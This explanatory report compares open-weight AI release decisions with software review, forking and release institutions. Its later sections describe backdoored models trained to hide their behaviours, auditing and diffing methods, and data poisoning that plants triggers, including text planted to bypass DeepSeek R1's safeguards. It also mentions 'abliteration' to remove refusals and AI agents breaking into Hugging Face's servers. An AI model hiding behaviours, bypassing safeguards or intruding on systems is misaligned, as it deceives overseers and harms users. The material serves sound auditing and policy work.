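# Governance institutions for open-weight model release: forks, review and release criteria

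## What is an open-weight release, and who decides on it?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. The release decision is the choice of whether to release those weights, when, to whom and on what terms. Open-source software projects face a similar choice with every new version, and over several decades they have built shared institutions for making it. Contributors review each other's code, anyone may copy a project and continue it separately, and many projects write down conditions that a version must meet before publication. For AI models, one company usually decides. This report examines whether communities, foundations, hosting platforms or public bodies can build equivalent institutions for models, and what obstacles they face.

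### Weights and source code

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, and often images, through the network, measures how far each output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. When training ends, the weights hold what the model has learned. The weights and a fairly short program that defines the network's structure are all anyone needs to run the model.

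Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a typical recent case. The company put the weights on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model's page there, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has the files, short code for starting the model on a server, and a licence specific to this model. The files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, so the model is too large for a home computer. The programmer Simon Willison, who keeps a dated log of Chinese releases, *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”* (2026), recommends a much smaller model for use on a decent laptop, a 27-billion-parameter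 one from Alibaba's Qwen team.

People often call open-weight models "open source", and the two ideas overlap, but source code is the human-readable text from which a programmer builds a program. Anyone who has it can read what the program does, change it and rebuild it. Weights are closer to the finished program. Users can run and alter them but usually cannot retrace how the developer made them, because most developers keep the training data and training code private. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper drawn from a meeting of experts with differing views, describes two further differences. An open-source licence must permit nearly any use, modification and redistribution, which many open models' licences do not. And nobody can yet analyse a model as fully as ordinary code, even with the weights and good documentation.

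Openness comes in degrees. The state news agency Xinhua reports in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that Moonshot published a technical report and some of its training infrastructure along with the weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The American research institute Ai2 (2026) publishes its training data too. The press uses the terms loosely. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) uses "open source" while explaining that for AI the phrase mostly means open weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* separates the two terms but says Kimi may be both, although Willison notes that Moonshot's own materials consistently call K3 "open weight". Who may use the term "open source" is still in dispute. Someone reviewing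 a model for release with only the weights lacks much of what a software reviewer would expect to see.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this asymmetry one of the defining features of the problem. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that itself publishes weights.

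The developer can delete the files from its own page, but anyone who has already downloaded them can still use them and post them elsewhere. For example, Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model in early 2023 under a research-only licence, and they leaked within a week, according to a July 2026 review of AI openness by OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology.

The developer also can't see how people use a model that runs on their own hardware. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, said in 2026 that it had found people using its model Claude in ways that might support biological weapons work, and that it had banned and reported the accounts. The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user by changing the model on its servers, but a developer of open weights can only publish a corrected version. Tse and colleagues point out that nothing obliges people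 who built on the old version to adopt the new one. Users can also deliberately remove the developer's safeguards. "Abliteration", an edit that stops a model from refusing requests, is common enough that CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated".

Few people can afford the machines to run a model of several terabytes, let alone retrain it, so Tse and colleagues think that the misuse risk from the largest models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But their analysis also shows that a professional team needs to strip the safeguards only once, and can then publish the result for users who could not have done it themselves.

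Many users want this same permanence. A hospital or ministry that has downloaded a model keeps it even if the developer later changes its prices or terms, and can process private data on its own computers. Open weights can also help defenders against cyberattacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, safeguards on leading closed models misclassified some of Hugging Face's investigative work as an attack and blocked it, so its staff turned to open-weight models. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign, and replied that he doubted open weights would make safeguards easier to develop.

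In 2024 Bateman and colleagues tentatively judged, based on the models of that time, that there was no compelling evidence of any major company releasing an open model that it clearly should not have. In September 2026 Anthropic's security researchers, quoted by Willison, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on a sample of 100 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. It took full control of the target program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview and none for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, which is a reason for others to repeat the test. Even so, a release decision in late 2026 concerns abilities that the 2024 experts had not seen in any open model.

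### The actors, and the one who decides

Several parties handle an open-weight model. The developer trains it and at first is the only one with the weights. A hosting platform then stores the files and makes them easy to find. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) describes Hugging Face as the primary global platform for hosting models since 2019, and ModelScope is a Chinese counterpart. A modifier trains the model further, compresses it or merges it with another, as AI Singapore did when it adapted Alibaba's Qwen to the languages of Southeast Asia. A serving company then runs the model on its own machines and sells access to people who lack the hardware. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, seven such companies offered it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Finally, a deployer uses the model in a product or workplace, as the Chinese display maker BOE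 has done on its production lines.

One organisation can have several of these roles. BOE both adapted and deployed its model, and Moonshot serves its own model. However, only the developer can act before the weights are public. A platform can take down a page and a serving company can refuse a customer, but by then other copies may be in circulation.

The developer normally makes the decision alone. Bateman and colleagues found in 2024 that a fairly small number of for-profit companies had made most release decisions for highly capable models, weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms internally and largely in private. Law had some influence, partly through the prospect of lawsuits and future rules. The releases of 2026 still fit this description. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro in October and set its own date for releasing the weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November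 and said the weights would follow "after completing necessary safety hardening", which Z.ai itself will judge. When DeepSeek brought out a new version of its V4 Pro model in August, Willison could not at first establish whether the company meant to publish the weights, which it later did.

Governments and commercial pressure can affect a developer's decision to release weights. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max in May 2026, but in July it promised to open those of its successor. Ben Thompson, an analyst cited by Willison, suspects that a speech in which Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source played a part. That is conjecture, but a government can influence a release without any formal procedure. Commercial pressure is easier to document. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026),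 in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines and spread it further than Moonshot could alone.

### The field in late 2026

Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent and MiniMax, publish most of the strongest open weights. On 3 December MiniMax unveiled a 2.74-trillion-parameter model and said that it planned to open the weights, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron series, and Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish some open-weight models, though OpenAI and Google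 also sell access to stronger closed ones. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, debuted in July with an open-weight model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented it as part of an American response to the Chinese lead.

How far these models trail closed ones depends on the measure. On the Intelligence Index of the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, above GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by how they perform on real users' long tasks, K3.1 Pro was first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures the gap as the time between the release of an open model's weights and the release of the earliest publicly available closed model with an equal score. According to Head Topics'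 *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, this lag has mostly been two to six months, and it was 64 days for K3.1 Pro. The comparison excludes unreleased closed models, so the lag behind the best existing systems may be longer.

Adoption has moved in the same direction. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the year to July 2026, according to the platform's data as reported by Xinhua. In August, Constellation Research quoted Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models (models that others make from existing weights), 2.6 times the total for Meta's. Google's models had 82,506. People's Daily reports that Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) through OpenRouter in the week of 9 to 15 November, the largest share of any country for the twenty-ninth week in a row. The OpenRouter figure covers all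 Chinese models, open or not.

These numbers deserve some caution. People's Daily also cites a ministry count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, while Longpre and colleagues count only 2.2 billion in their whole history of Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. The ministry may be counting other platforms and a busier year, but readers can't tell because the figure comes without a method. In any case, downloads show distribution and developers' interest better than they show use. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so an automated system that fetches the same model every night adds to the total.

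### Review, forks, release criteria, and a test for decisions

This report uses three concepts from software throughout. In a review, someone other than the author examines a model or a change to it. A fork is a copy or modified version of a model that others maintain independently of the original developer. Release criteria are conditions, written in advance, that a model must meet before its developer publishes the weights.

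A company can have all of these on paper and still publish exactly what it meant to publish. Bateman and colleagues ask, as a minimum, that release decisions be consistent, transparent and free of arbitrariness, and that they weigh society's interests along with the company's. The working test here is this reference's own and asks for somewhat more. A release decision is meaningful if it meets four conditions:

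1. It follows criteria that someone set beforehand.
2. Outsiders can check it.
3. It changes what people can obtain.
4. The decision-maker can revise it as evidence arrives.

The first condition stops a developer from choosing its standard after seeing the results. Under the second, a statement that testing is complete counts only if someone outside the company can examine or repeat the tests. The third is the hardest for a single developer to meet, because withholding a model changes very little for the public if a rival offers equally capable weights. It is also relevant to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

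Revision, the fourth condition, is harder after publication. A developer can publish a model it has held back once the evidence is reassuring, but it cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. It can still warn users, remove the files from its own page and set stricter criteria for the next model. Most of the opportunity to reconsider therefore comes before the weights are public. Staged release uses this period by widening access in steps, for example from vetted testers to paid remote access to public weights, and the developer can stop at any step before the last.

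## How do software projects review, fork and release code?

Debian, the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux kernel all publish their rules for releasing software, but they differ in who decides. Debian relies on written criteria and a release team, Apache on a vote, and the kernel on the judgement of one person at the top of a chain of maintainers.

### Debian: criteria and a freeze

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble from tens of thousands of separate programs, or packages. A maintainer looks after each package and uploads new versions to a collection named "unstable". Scripts then copy a version into "testing", the draft of the next official release, once it satisfies five criteria that Debian publishes on its website:

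- It has spent 10, 5 or 2 days in unstable, depending on how urgent the maintainer says it is.
- It compiles on every type of processor that earlier versions supported.
- It has no release-critical bugs that the version already in testing lacks.
- Everything it depends on is in testing or arrives at the same time.
- Installing it breaks nothing that is already there.

Debian treats bugs graded critical, grave or serious as release-critical. Any user can report a bug, so an outsider who finds a serious fault can hold back a package, at least until someone assesses the report.

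In ordinary times no member of the release team looks at these movements. Before a release the team takes over by degrees, in a process that Debian calls the freeze. Debian set these stages for version 13, code-named "trixie":

| From | Stage | What may still change | Who lets it into testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | Transition and toolchain freeze | Nothing large or disruptive, and no build tools | Scripts, under the usual rules |
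| 15 April 2025 | Soft freeze | Small, targeted fixes; no new packages | Scripts, after at least 10 days; the team may block a change |
| 15 May 2025 | Hard freeze | For key packages and those without automated tests, mainly fixes for serious bugs | The release team for those packages; scripts after 20 days for the rest |
| 27 July 2025 | Full freeze | Mainly fixes for serious bugs, in any package | The release team, for every change |

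To get a change admitted in the last stages before a Debian release, a maintainer files a request that explains the problem, describes how they checked that the fix works, and includes a document showing every line that differs between the version in testing and the proposed one. The document includes older changes that never reached testing, so nobody can use a small new change to bring in an old one unnoticed. If the document is big or contains unrelated changes, Debian tells the maintainer not to upload the package.

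Throughout the freeze, scripts continue to remove packages with unresolved release-critical bugs, along with anything that depends on them. Only key packages are exempt. A package removed after the soft freeze begins cannot return, so a neglected program usually misses the release and the others ship without it.

The release team also consults developers on its own rules. In Debian's *Updates to the trixie freeze policy* (2024), it asked them to comment on a draft four months before the first stage began. The draft had five stages and no start date for the full freeze, while the final timetable had four stages, each with a date. Debian 13 came out on 9 August 2025, thirteen days into the full freeze.

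Debian's release managers may still make exceptions as they see fit, and Debian warns maintainers not to treat an exception as a precedent. The release managers can also let in a new library that breaks other packages if they think the result is better overall. Maintainers' requests are on a public bug tracker, so outsiders can at least see what the team allowed and the reasons the maintainer gave.

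### Apache: a vote that members must prepare for

The Apache Software Foundation, a US non-profit, is the legal home of several hundred software projects, including the Apache web server. A management committee runs each project. Only committee members can cast binding votes, but projects encourage others to cast advisory ones. A release needs at least three binding votes in favour, and more in favour than against. Voting should stay open for at least 72 hours so members in every time zone can take part. The release manager, who prepares the new version, also has to vote explicitly.

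Before committee members vote in favour of a release, the Apache Software Foundation's *release policy* also requires them to download the source code to their own hardware and check its cryptographic signatures, which show who prepared the files and whether anyone has altered them since. They must then compile the program and test it on their own platform. If members follow the rule, at least three people have built and run each version before the public gets it.

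A single member can veto a change to the code, and only that member can lift the veto. To prevent arbitrary vetoes, the Apache Software Foundation requires a technical justification, for instance that the change opens a security hole. No one can veto a release, plausibly because a veto would let one person withhold every other improvement in the new version from users, whereas rejecting a change leaves the project as it was. Projects usually cancel the vote when someone finds a serious problem, but in most cases the release manager makes the final decision. A majority can still publish a release over the objection of a member who thinks it harmful. This is tolerable for software because a later version can correct the mistake.

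Apache's programme for new projects is called the Incubator. While a project is in it, the project's own members vote first and the Incubator's committee then holds the binding vote, according to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the project graduates, its own committee decides alone.

### The Linux kernel: a chain of trust

The kernel, the core of every Linux system, manages the hardware and shares it among programs. According to *How the development process works*, in the Linux kernel documentation, only Linus Torvalds, who started the project, can merge changes into mainline, the main version. Kernel developers don't vote on releases or work through a fixed list of criteria.

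Torvalds cannot read everything he merges. Of the more than 9,500 changes in version 2.6.38, from 2011, he picked only 112 himself. The rest came through subsystem maintainers, each responsible for one area such as networking or memory management. A developer posts a proposed change, called a patch, to a mailing list, where other developers comment on it. If the area's maintainer accepts the patch, it goes into the maintainer's own copy of the code and then into linux-next, a shared version for testing all the pending changes together. Some maintainers collect patches from others below them, though the chain rarely exceeds two or three links. Torvalds looks closely at some of what arrives and generally trusts the maintainers for the rest.

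A new version of the Linux kernel appears every two or three months. Torvalds first accepts new features during a "merge window" of about two weeks, at a rate approaching 1,000 changes a day. He then closes the window and publishes the first release candidate, a trial version for testing. Over the next six to ten weeks, developers should submit only fixes, and he publishes a new candidate about once a week. Version 5.4, for example, had eight candidates between 30 September and 17 November 2019 before the final release on 24 November.

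The main measure of whether a release is ready is the list of regressions, meaning things that worked in earlier versions and no longer do. Developers aim to fix every known regression, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, most versions are released with a handful remaining. Delaying a release makes changes pile up for the next merge window, which causes more regressions then. The list therefore guides the decision to release but does not dictate it. This is workable partly because fixes follow quickly.

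A separate "stable team" makes those repairs. It accepts a patch only if the patch fixes a significant bug and is already in mainline, so users don't lose the fix when they upgrade. Version 5.2 received 21 stable updates between 14 July and 11 October 2019. Maintainers support some versions for much longer when they have the need and the time.

### The fork as a check on those in charge

In all three systems, whoever decides can still decide badly, whether that is a release manager, a committee majority or Torvalds. As a last resort, contributors and users who object can fork the project, because the open-source licence lets them copy the code and develop it separately. They normally cannot take the project's name, which is often a trademark, and they have to persuade users to follow. Even so, the possibility of a fork gives maintainers a reason to listen. Two recent licence disputes led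 to forks.

Terraform is a program that companies use to set up servers and networks from written configuration files. On 10 August 2023 its owner, HashiCorp, moved future versions from an open-source licence to one that bars some competing commercial uses. A group of companies that depended on Terraform for their business published a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse the change. When it did not, they forked the last version under the old licence, and on 20 September the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, took in the fork under the name OpenTofu. The first version for general use followed in January 2024. OpenTofu has since added features of its own, including long-requested encryption of the file that records the state of a user's systems. The fork gave users a second supplier, but HashiCorp did not restore the old licence. IBM completed its purchase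 of the company in February 2025.

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory for speed. On 20 March 2024 its owner announced that new versions would come under two licences that restrict how cloud companies can sell the software as a service. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a fork of the last open-source version, with backers including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Oracle. Several Redis maintainers moved to Valkey. That October, Amazon began to offer Valkey to its cloud customers at a lower price than Redis. In May 2025 the Redis company added an open-source licence as a third option, and its chief executive acknowledged that the earlier change had damaged relations with the community. The fork was probably not the only reason for the reversal, but it gave users an open-source version to use in the meantime.

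Large or specialised companies with paid engineers backed both forks, and their own revenue was at stake. Users who are scattered and poor have the same legal right to fork but are much less able to use it. Both disputes were also about access. Forking gave users an alternative to terms they disliked, but it cannot stop a release that someone thinks is dangerous, because the original remains available.

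### What a private fork costs

Most forks are less visible. A company changes an open-source program to suit itself and keeps the changes in house. Whenever the original project publishes a new version, the company's engineers must reapply their changes and resolve any conflicts, or go without the latest security fixes.

Boehm (2026), in *Navigating AI and Digital Sovereignty Through Open Governance*, calls forking a trap and gives figures for the work involved. He works for the Linux Foundation and co-wrote its 2026 report on open source in Europe, which draws on a survey of 367 organisations and ten interviews. Of the organisations surveyed, 48% keep private forks. Those that do typically spend 311 hours per release cycle on patching, and heavy forkers average close to 3,000.

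The figure of 311 hours covers 9.5 forks, or about 33 hours each, according to Clubic's *Open source* (2026), a French account of the report. Clubic adds that 28% of the organisations with forks could not quantify the time, so the estimate rests on those that could. It also reports that the survey ran from June to August and recruited partly through the Linux Foundation's own networks. Companies already involved in open source are therefore probably over-represented, and the 48% may not hold for European companies in general.

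The foundation also has an interest in the answer, since it hosts the shared projects it recommends as the alternative. In its report, organisations with advanced open-source governance, meaning formal arrangements for using and contributing to such software, have benefits of 4.6 times their costs, against 3.6 times for those with none. These ratios come from 87 organisations' own estimates, and Clubic notes that the report does not claim that governance explains the gap. In an earlier global survey of more than 500 IT leaders, the Linux Foundation (2026) found that 49% build internal workarounds for features missing from open-source projects, at an average cost of $670,000 a year. Not every workaround is a fork, so the two surveys do not measure the same thing.

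The basic finding is still credible, because each company has to repeat the work on its own with every upstream release. For some companies, a feature that upstream refuses to add will be worth the 33 hours. OpenTofu and Valkey share maintenance among several companies, and a foundation gives competitors a neutral place to do that. Boehm reports that 52% of organisations in the European survey preferred projects hosted by a foundation, while 31% preferred projects led by a single vendor and 17% preferred purely community-run ones.

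### The xz backdoor: when the reviewer is the attacker

XZ Utils is a small set of data-compression tools that almost every Linux system includes. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. During 2022 other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. He answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that XZ Utils was an unpaid hobby project. By early 2023 Jia Tan could merge changes directly, and that March he or she published a release.

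The attack came in February 2024, with version 5.6.0. Jia Tan had hidden most of the malicious code in the public repository, in compressed files disguised as test data. The script that extracted this code and built it into the program was in the packaged archive that distributions download, but not in the repository, where a reviewer would normally look. On some Linux systems, the remote login software indirectly loads part of xz, and there the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the machine.

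Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer and PostgreSQL developer, found the backdoor while measuring something else. Logins on his Debian test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release. By then the compromised versions had reached Debian's unstable and testing collections and pre-release versions of Fedora, another Linux distribution, but not Debian's stable release. Debian went back to the older code within days.

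Debian's staged system contained the damage without detecting it. Its criteria for moving a package into testing catch faults that someone has reported or that a test reveals, and a well-made backdoor triggers neither reports nor test failures. Apache's rules might not have caught it either. Voters would have found a valid signature, since the attacker was a real maintainer, and the backdoor activated only in certain builds. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have exposed the extra script, but such archives routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks. The three-vote requirement would have helped, though, because xz had too few active maintainers to meet it.

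Other projects also have maintainers in Collin's position. Someone who does essential work in spare time, under pressure from users, has good reason to welcome a capable helper and little time to ask who the helper is. Even on a project as large as the Linux kernel, most maintainers also have day jobs, according to its documentation. Paying Collin would have eased the pressure, though a paid maintainer working alone can also trust the wrong person. One case cannot show how often such attacks succeed. Freund found the backdoor because of a delay that a more careful attacker might have avoided, so others like it could exist.

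The burden on maintainers has grown since. According to Clubic, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who leads the kernel's stable team, says published kernel vulnerabilities have risen from 55 to 230 a week since AI tools arrived. Some are real bugs, including a few old ones. But in tests with students in Amsterdam, nearly half of the changes that AI tools produced were wrong, and kernel maintainers now require authors to prove that a change works. Boehm is more hopeful, as 60% of respondents to his survey said AI tools had made contributing easier by helping with documentation or with reviewing proposed changes. He suggests projects could eventually require AI-assisted sorting of contributions to reduce maintainers' work.

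### Five conditions that make these institutions work

The procedures differ a great deal, but they all rest on five features of software that developers can usually take for granted. Each feature affects whether the same institutions could work for model weights.

**Reviewers can read a change line by line.** Debian's release team looks at a list of altered lines, and kernel developers comment on individual patches. Even in a program with millions of lines, a reviewer needs to understand only the changed part and what it affects. The xz attacker avoided this kind of review by putting malicious code in files that people do not read.

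**Anyone can rebuild a program from its source code.** Reviewing source code is of little use if the program that users install was built from something else. Apache's voters compile the source themselves, and Debian admits packages to testing only if its own machines have built them. In the xz case, the machines correctly built what was in the release archive, but its contents differed from the source that reviewers had seen, so rebuilding helps only when it starts from the reviewed source.

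**Fixes flow back upstream.** When a user finds a fault and sends in a correction, every later version carries it, so having many users can make up for having few reviewers. The kernel protects this flow by requiring that stable fixes already be in mainline. A private fork interrupts the flow of fixes both to and from the original project. According to Clubic, 59% of the European organisations surveyed send their corrections back to the original project, so a large minority do not.

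**Projects can work with imperfect review because they can replace a faulty version.** The Linux kernel ships with known regressions, and Apache lets a majority override objections, because another version can follow soon. Debian could withdraw the bad xz release because its users already received updates through a channel it controls. Replacement works only if users install the update, and it cannot undo harm that happened before they did.

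**Copying a project and continuing it are cheap.** Valkey's founders started with all the code that Redis had published under its old licence, and they needed no permission to use it. They paid engineers to continue the work but did not have to pay for the original development again. If copying and continuing a project were expensive, the right to fork would be of little practical use, and maintainers would have little reason to fear it. Continuing a fork still takes work, as the 311 hours show, and it depends on someone being willing to keep paying for that work.

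## What can a reviewer check in a model?

When a Debian maintainer asks for a late change, the release team reads every line that differs from the version it already has. A simple program can likewise list every weight that differs between a model and its fine-tuned version, but the list is of little use to a reviewer because a person cannot interpret the individual numbers.

### Why nobody can read a change to weights

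Consider a single unit in a neural network. It multiplies three inputs by three weights, adds the results, and passes the sum on if it is above zero. Otherwise it passes on nothing. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the weights slightly:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Sum for inputs 1, 0.4, 0 | Sum for inputs 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.42 | −1.10 | 0.73 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
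| After | 0.44 | −1.07 | 0.70 | 0.012 | 0.07 |

The unit used to pass on nothing for the first set of inputs and now passes on a small signal. It was already active for the second set and still is. The reviewer can see the whole change but can't tell whether it matters, because that depends on which inputs occur in practice, what they represent, and what later units do with the result. In a real network, most inputs are the outputs of other units, whose weights fine-tuning has usually changed as well.

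Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. Reading one per second would take nearly 89,000 years and would not reveal what the model does. Some developers publish a fine-tune as an adapter, a smaller set of numbers that software adds to the original weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, an adapter of a common size has about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adding it can still change all 16.8 million weights, and its numbers are no easier to interpret.

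*The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) contrasts model weights with software, where people can attribute each line to someone and argue about it. This difference also helps attackers. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) explains that security tools can flag a modification to code, whereas malicious training data becomes part of what the model has learned. Reviewers therefore have to work indirectly, by testing a model's behaviour, studying its internals or checking how the developer made it.

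### Behavioural tests and full-access audits

In a black-box test, the reviewer gives the model prompts and examines its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this as the minimum for any informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system and works for any kind of model. A reviewer who gets dangerous instructions from the model has found a fault. Refusals show how the model responds to the tested prompts, but they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to others.

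Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Testers choose the ones that seem relevant and can miss failures outside the usual test sets, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault.

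Casper and colleagues recommend two further kinds of access. White-box access gives an auditor the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values that the network computes for each input. The auditor can then search for failures more efficiently by calculating which changes to an input would most affect the output. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which can bring out dormant abilities. Worst-case tests before a release rely on this. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, methods and the developer's own test results, and helps an auditor trace a fault to its source. Publishing the weights gives everyone white-box access but not outside-the-box access.

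It is less clear how much the first kind helps. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 variants of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to admit to it. An automated investigator using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each variant 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was correct.

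With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied passages for the variant to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine or alter the model's internals did worse. They helped with some variants trained on documents describing the hidden behaviour, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made little difference to those trained on sample conversations. A tool that steered the model's activations towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes neglected a useful tool or failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence it had.

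Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late-2026 standards, so a stronger investigator might do better. But Haiku 4.5 was told that each variant had a planted behaviour, and it had ten guesses. Someone reviewing a new release doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

### Comparing a model before and after a change

Reviewers who have both the original and the fine-tuned model can use model diffing to look for what changed, usually by comparing the two models' activations on the same text. One tool, the crosscoder, learns a shared dictionary of concepts from both sets of activations and records how each model represents each concept. If a concept's representation in one model has almost no strength, the concept probably belongs only to the other. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) warns that training the crosscoder can produce this result even for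 a concept that both models use. It describes model diffing as a new field without mature tools.

The method has improved for small, targeted changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tests a new version on ten models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, including some trained on false facts. The researchers found the internal directions responsible for the changed behaviour and used them to reduce it, but methods without a learned dictionary did equally well. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares separately developed models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, so a reviewer doesn't always need the original model.

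Another method aims to find hidden behaviour without knowing what it is. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to match the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts rarely touch on the hidden behaviour, so the clean model doesn't learn it. The reviewer then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

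Haselhorst and colleagues used this difference to rank 518 groups of prompts and scored the top ten places, with 1 as a perfect ranking. For a suspect model that reacted to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the better of two measures scored 0.74, compared with 0.01 for a random order. The score for a well-known model with a fixed trigger phrase was 0.34. The researchers included some groups because they expected any large collection to have prompts close to the triggers. The method may find less if a real reviewer's collection has nothing similar.

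Evidence of a hidden behaviour doesn't always show how to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from Inria Paris, studies models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. Internal features separated prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes only part of the suspect model on a small, fixed set of examples. This exposed hidden behaviours in controlled settings without the trigger, but nobody has yet compared it thoroughly with other auditing methods.

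### How little poisoned data it takes

Developers train models on text from the public web, so an outsider can plant a hidden behaviour without the developer's knowledge. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much malicious text this takes. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular trigger.

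One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

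Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the study doesn't show that more complex behaviours need equally little data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards. In a separate test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Their largest model was far smaller than the leading open-weight models of 2026.

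Banerjee and Aarne report a case from outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines text that outsiders can add to other people's websites, such as public comments. It estimates that such text has a 0.15% chance of inclusion across Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Even at that rate, it could affect more documents than the Wikipedia portion of Ai2's Dolma 3 training data, which is 0.067% of the collection.

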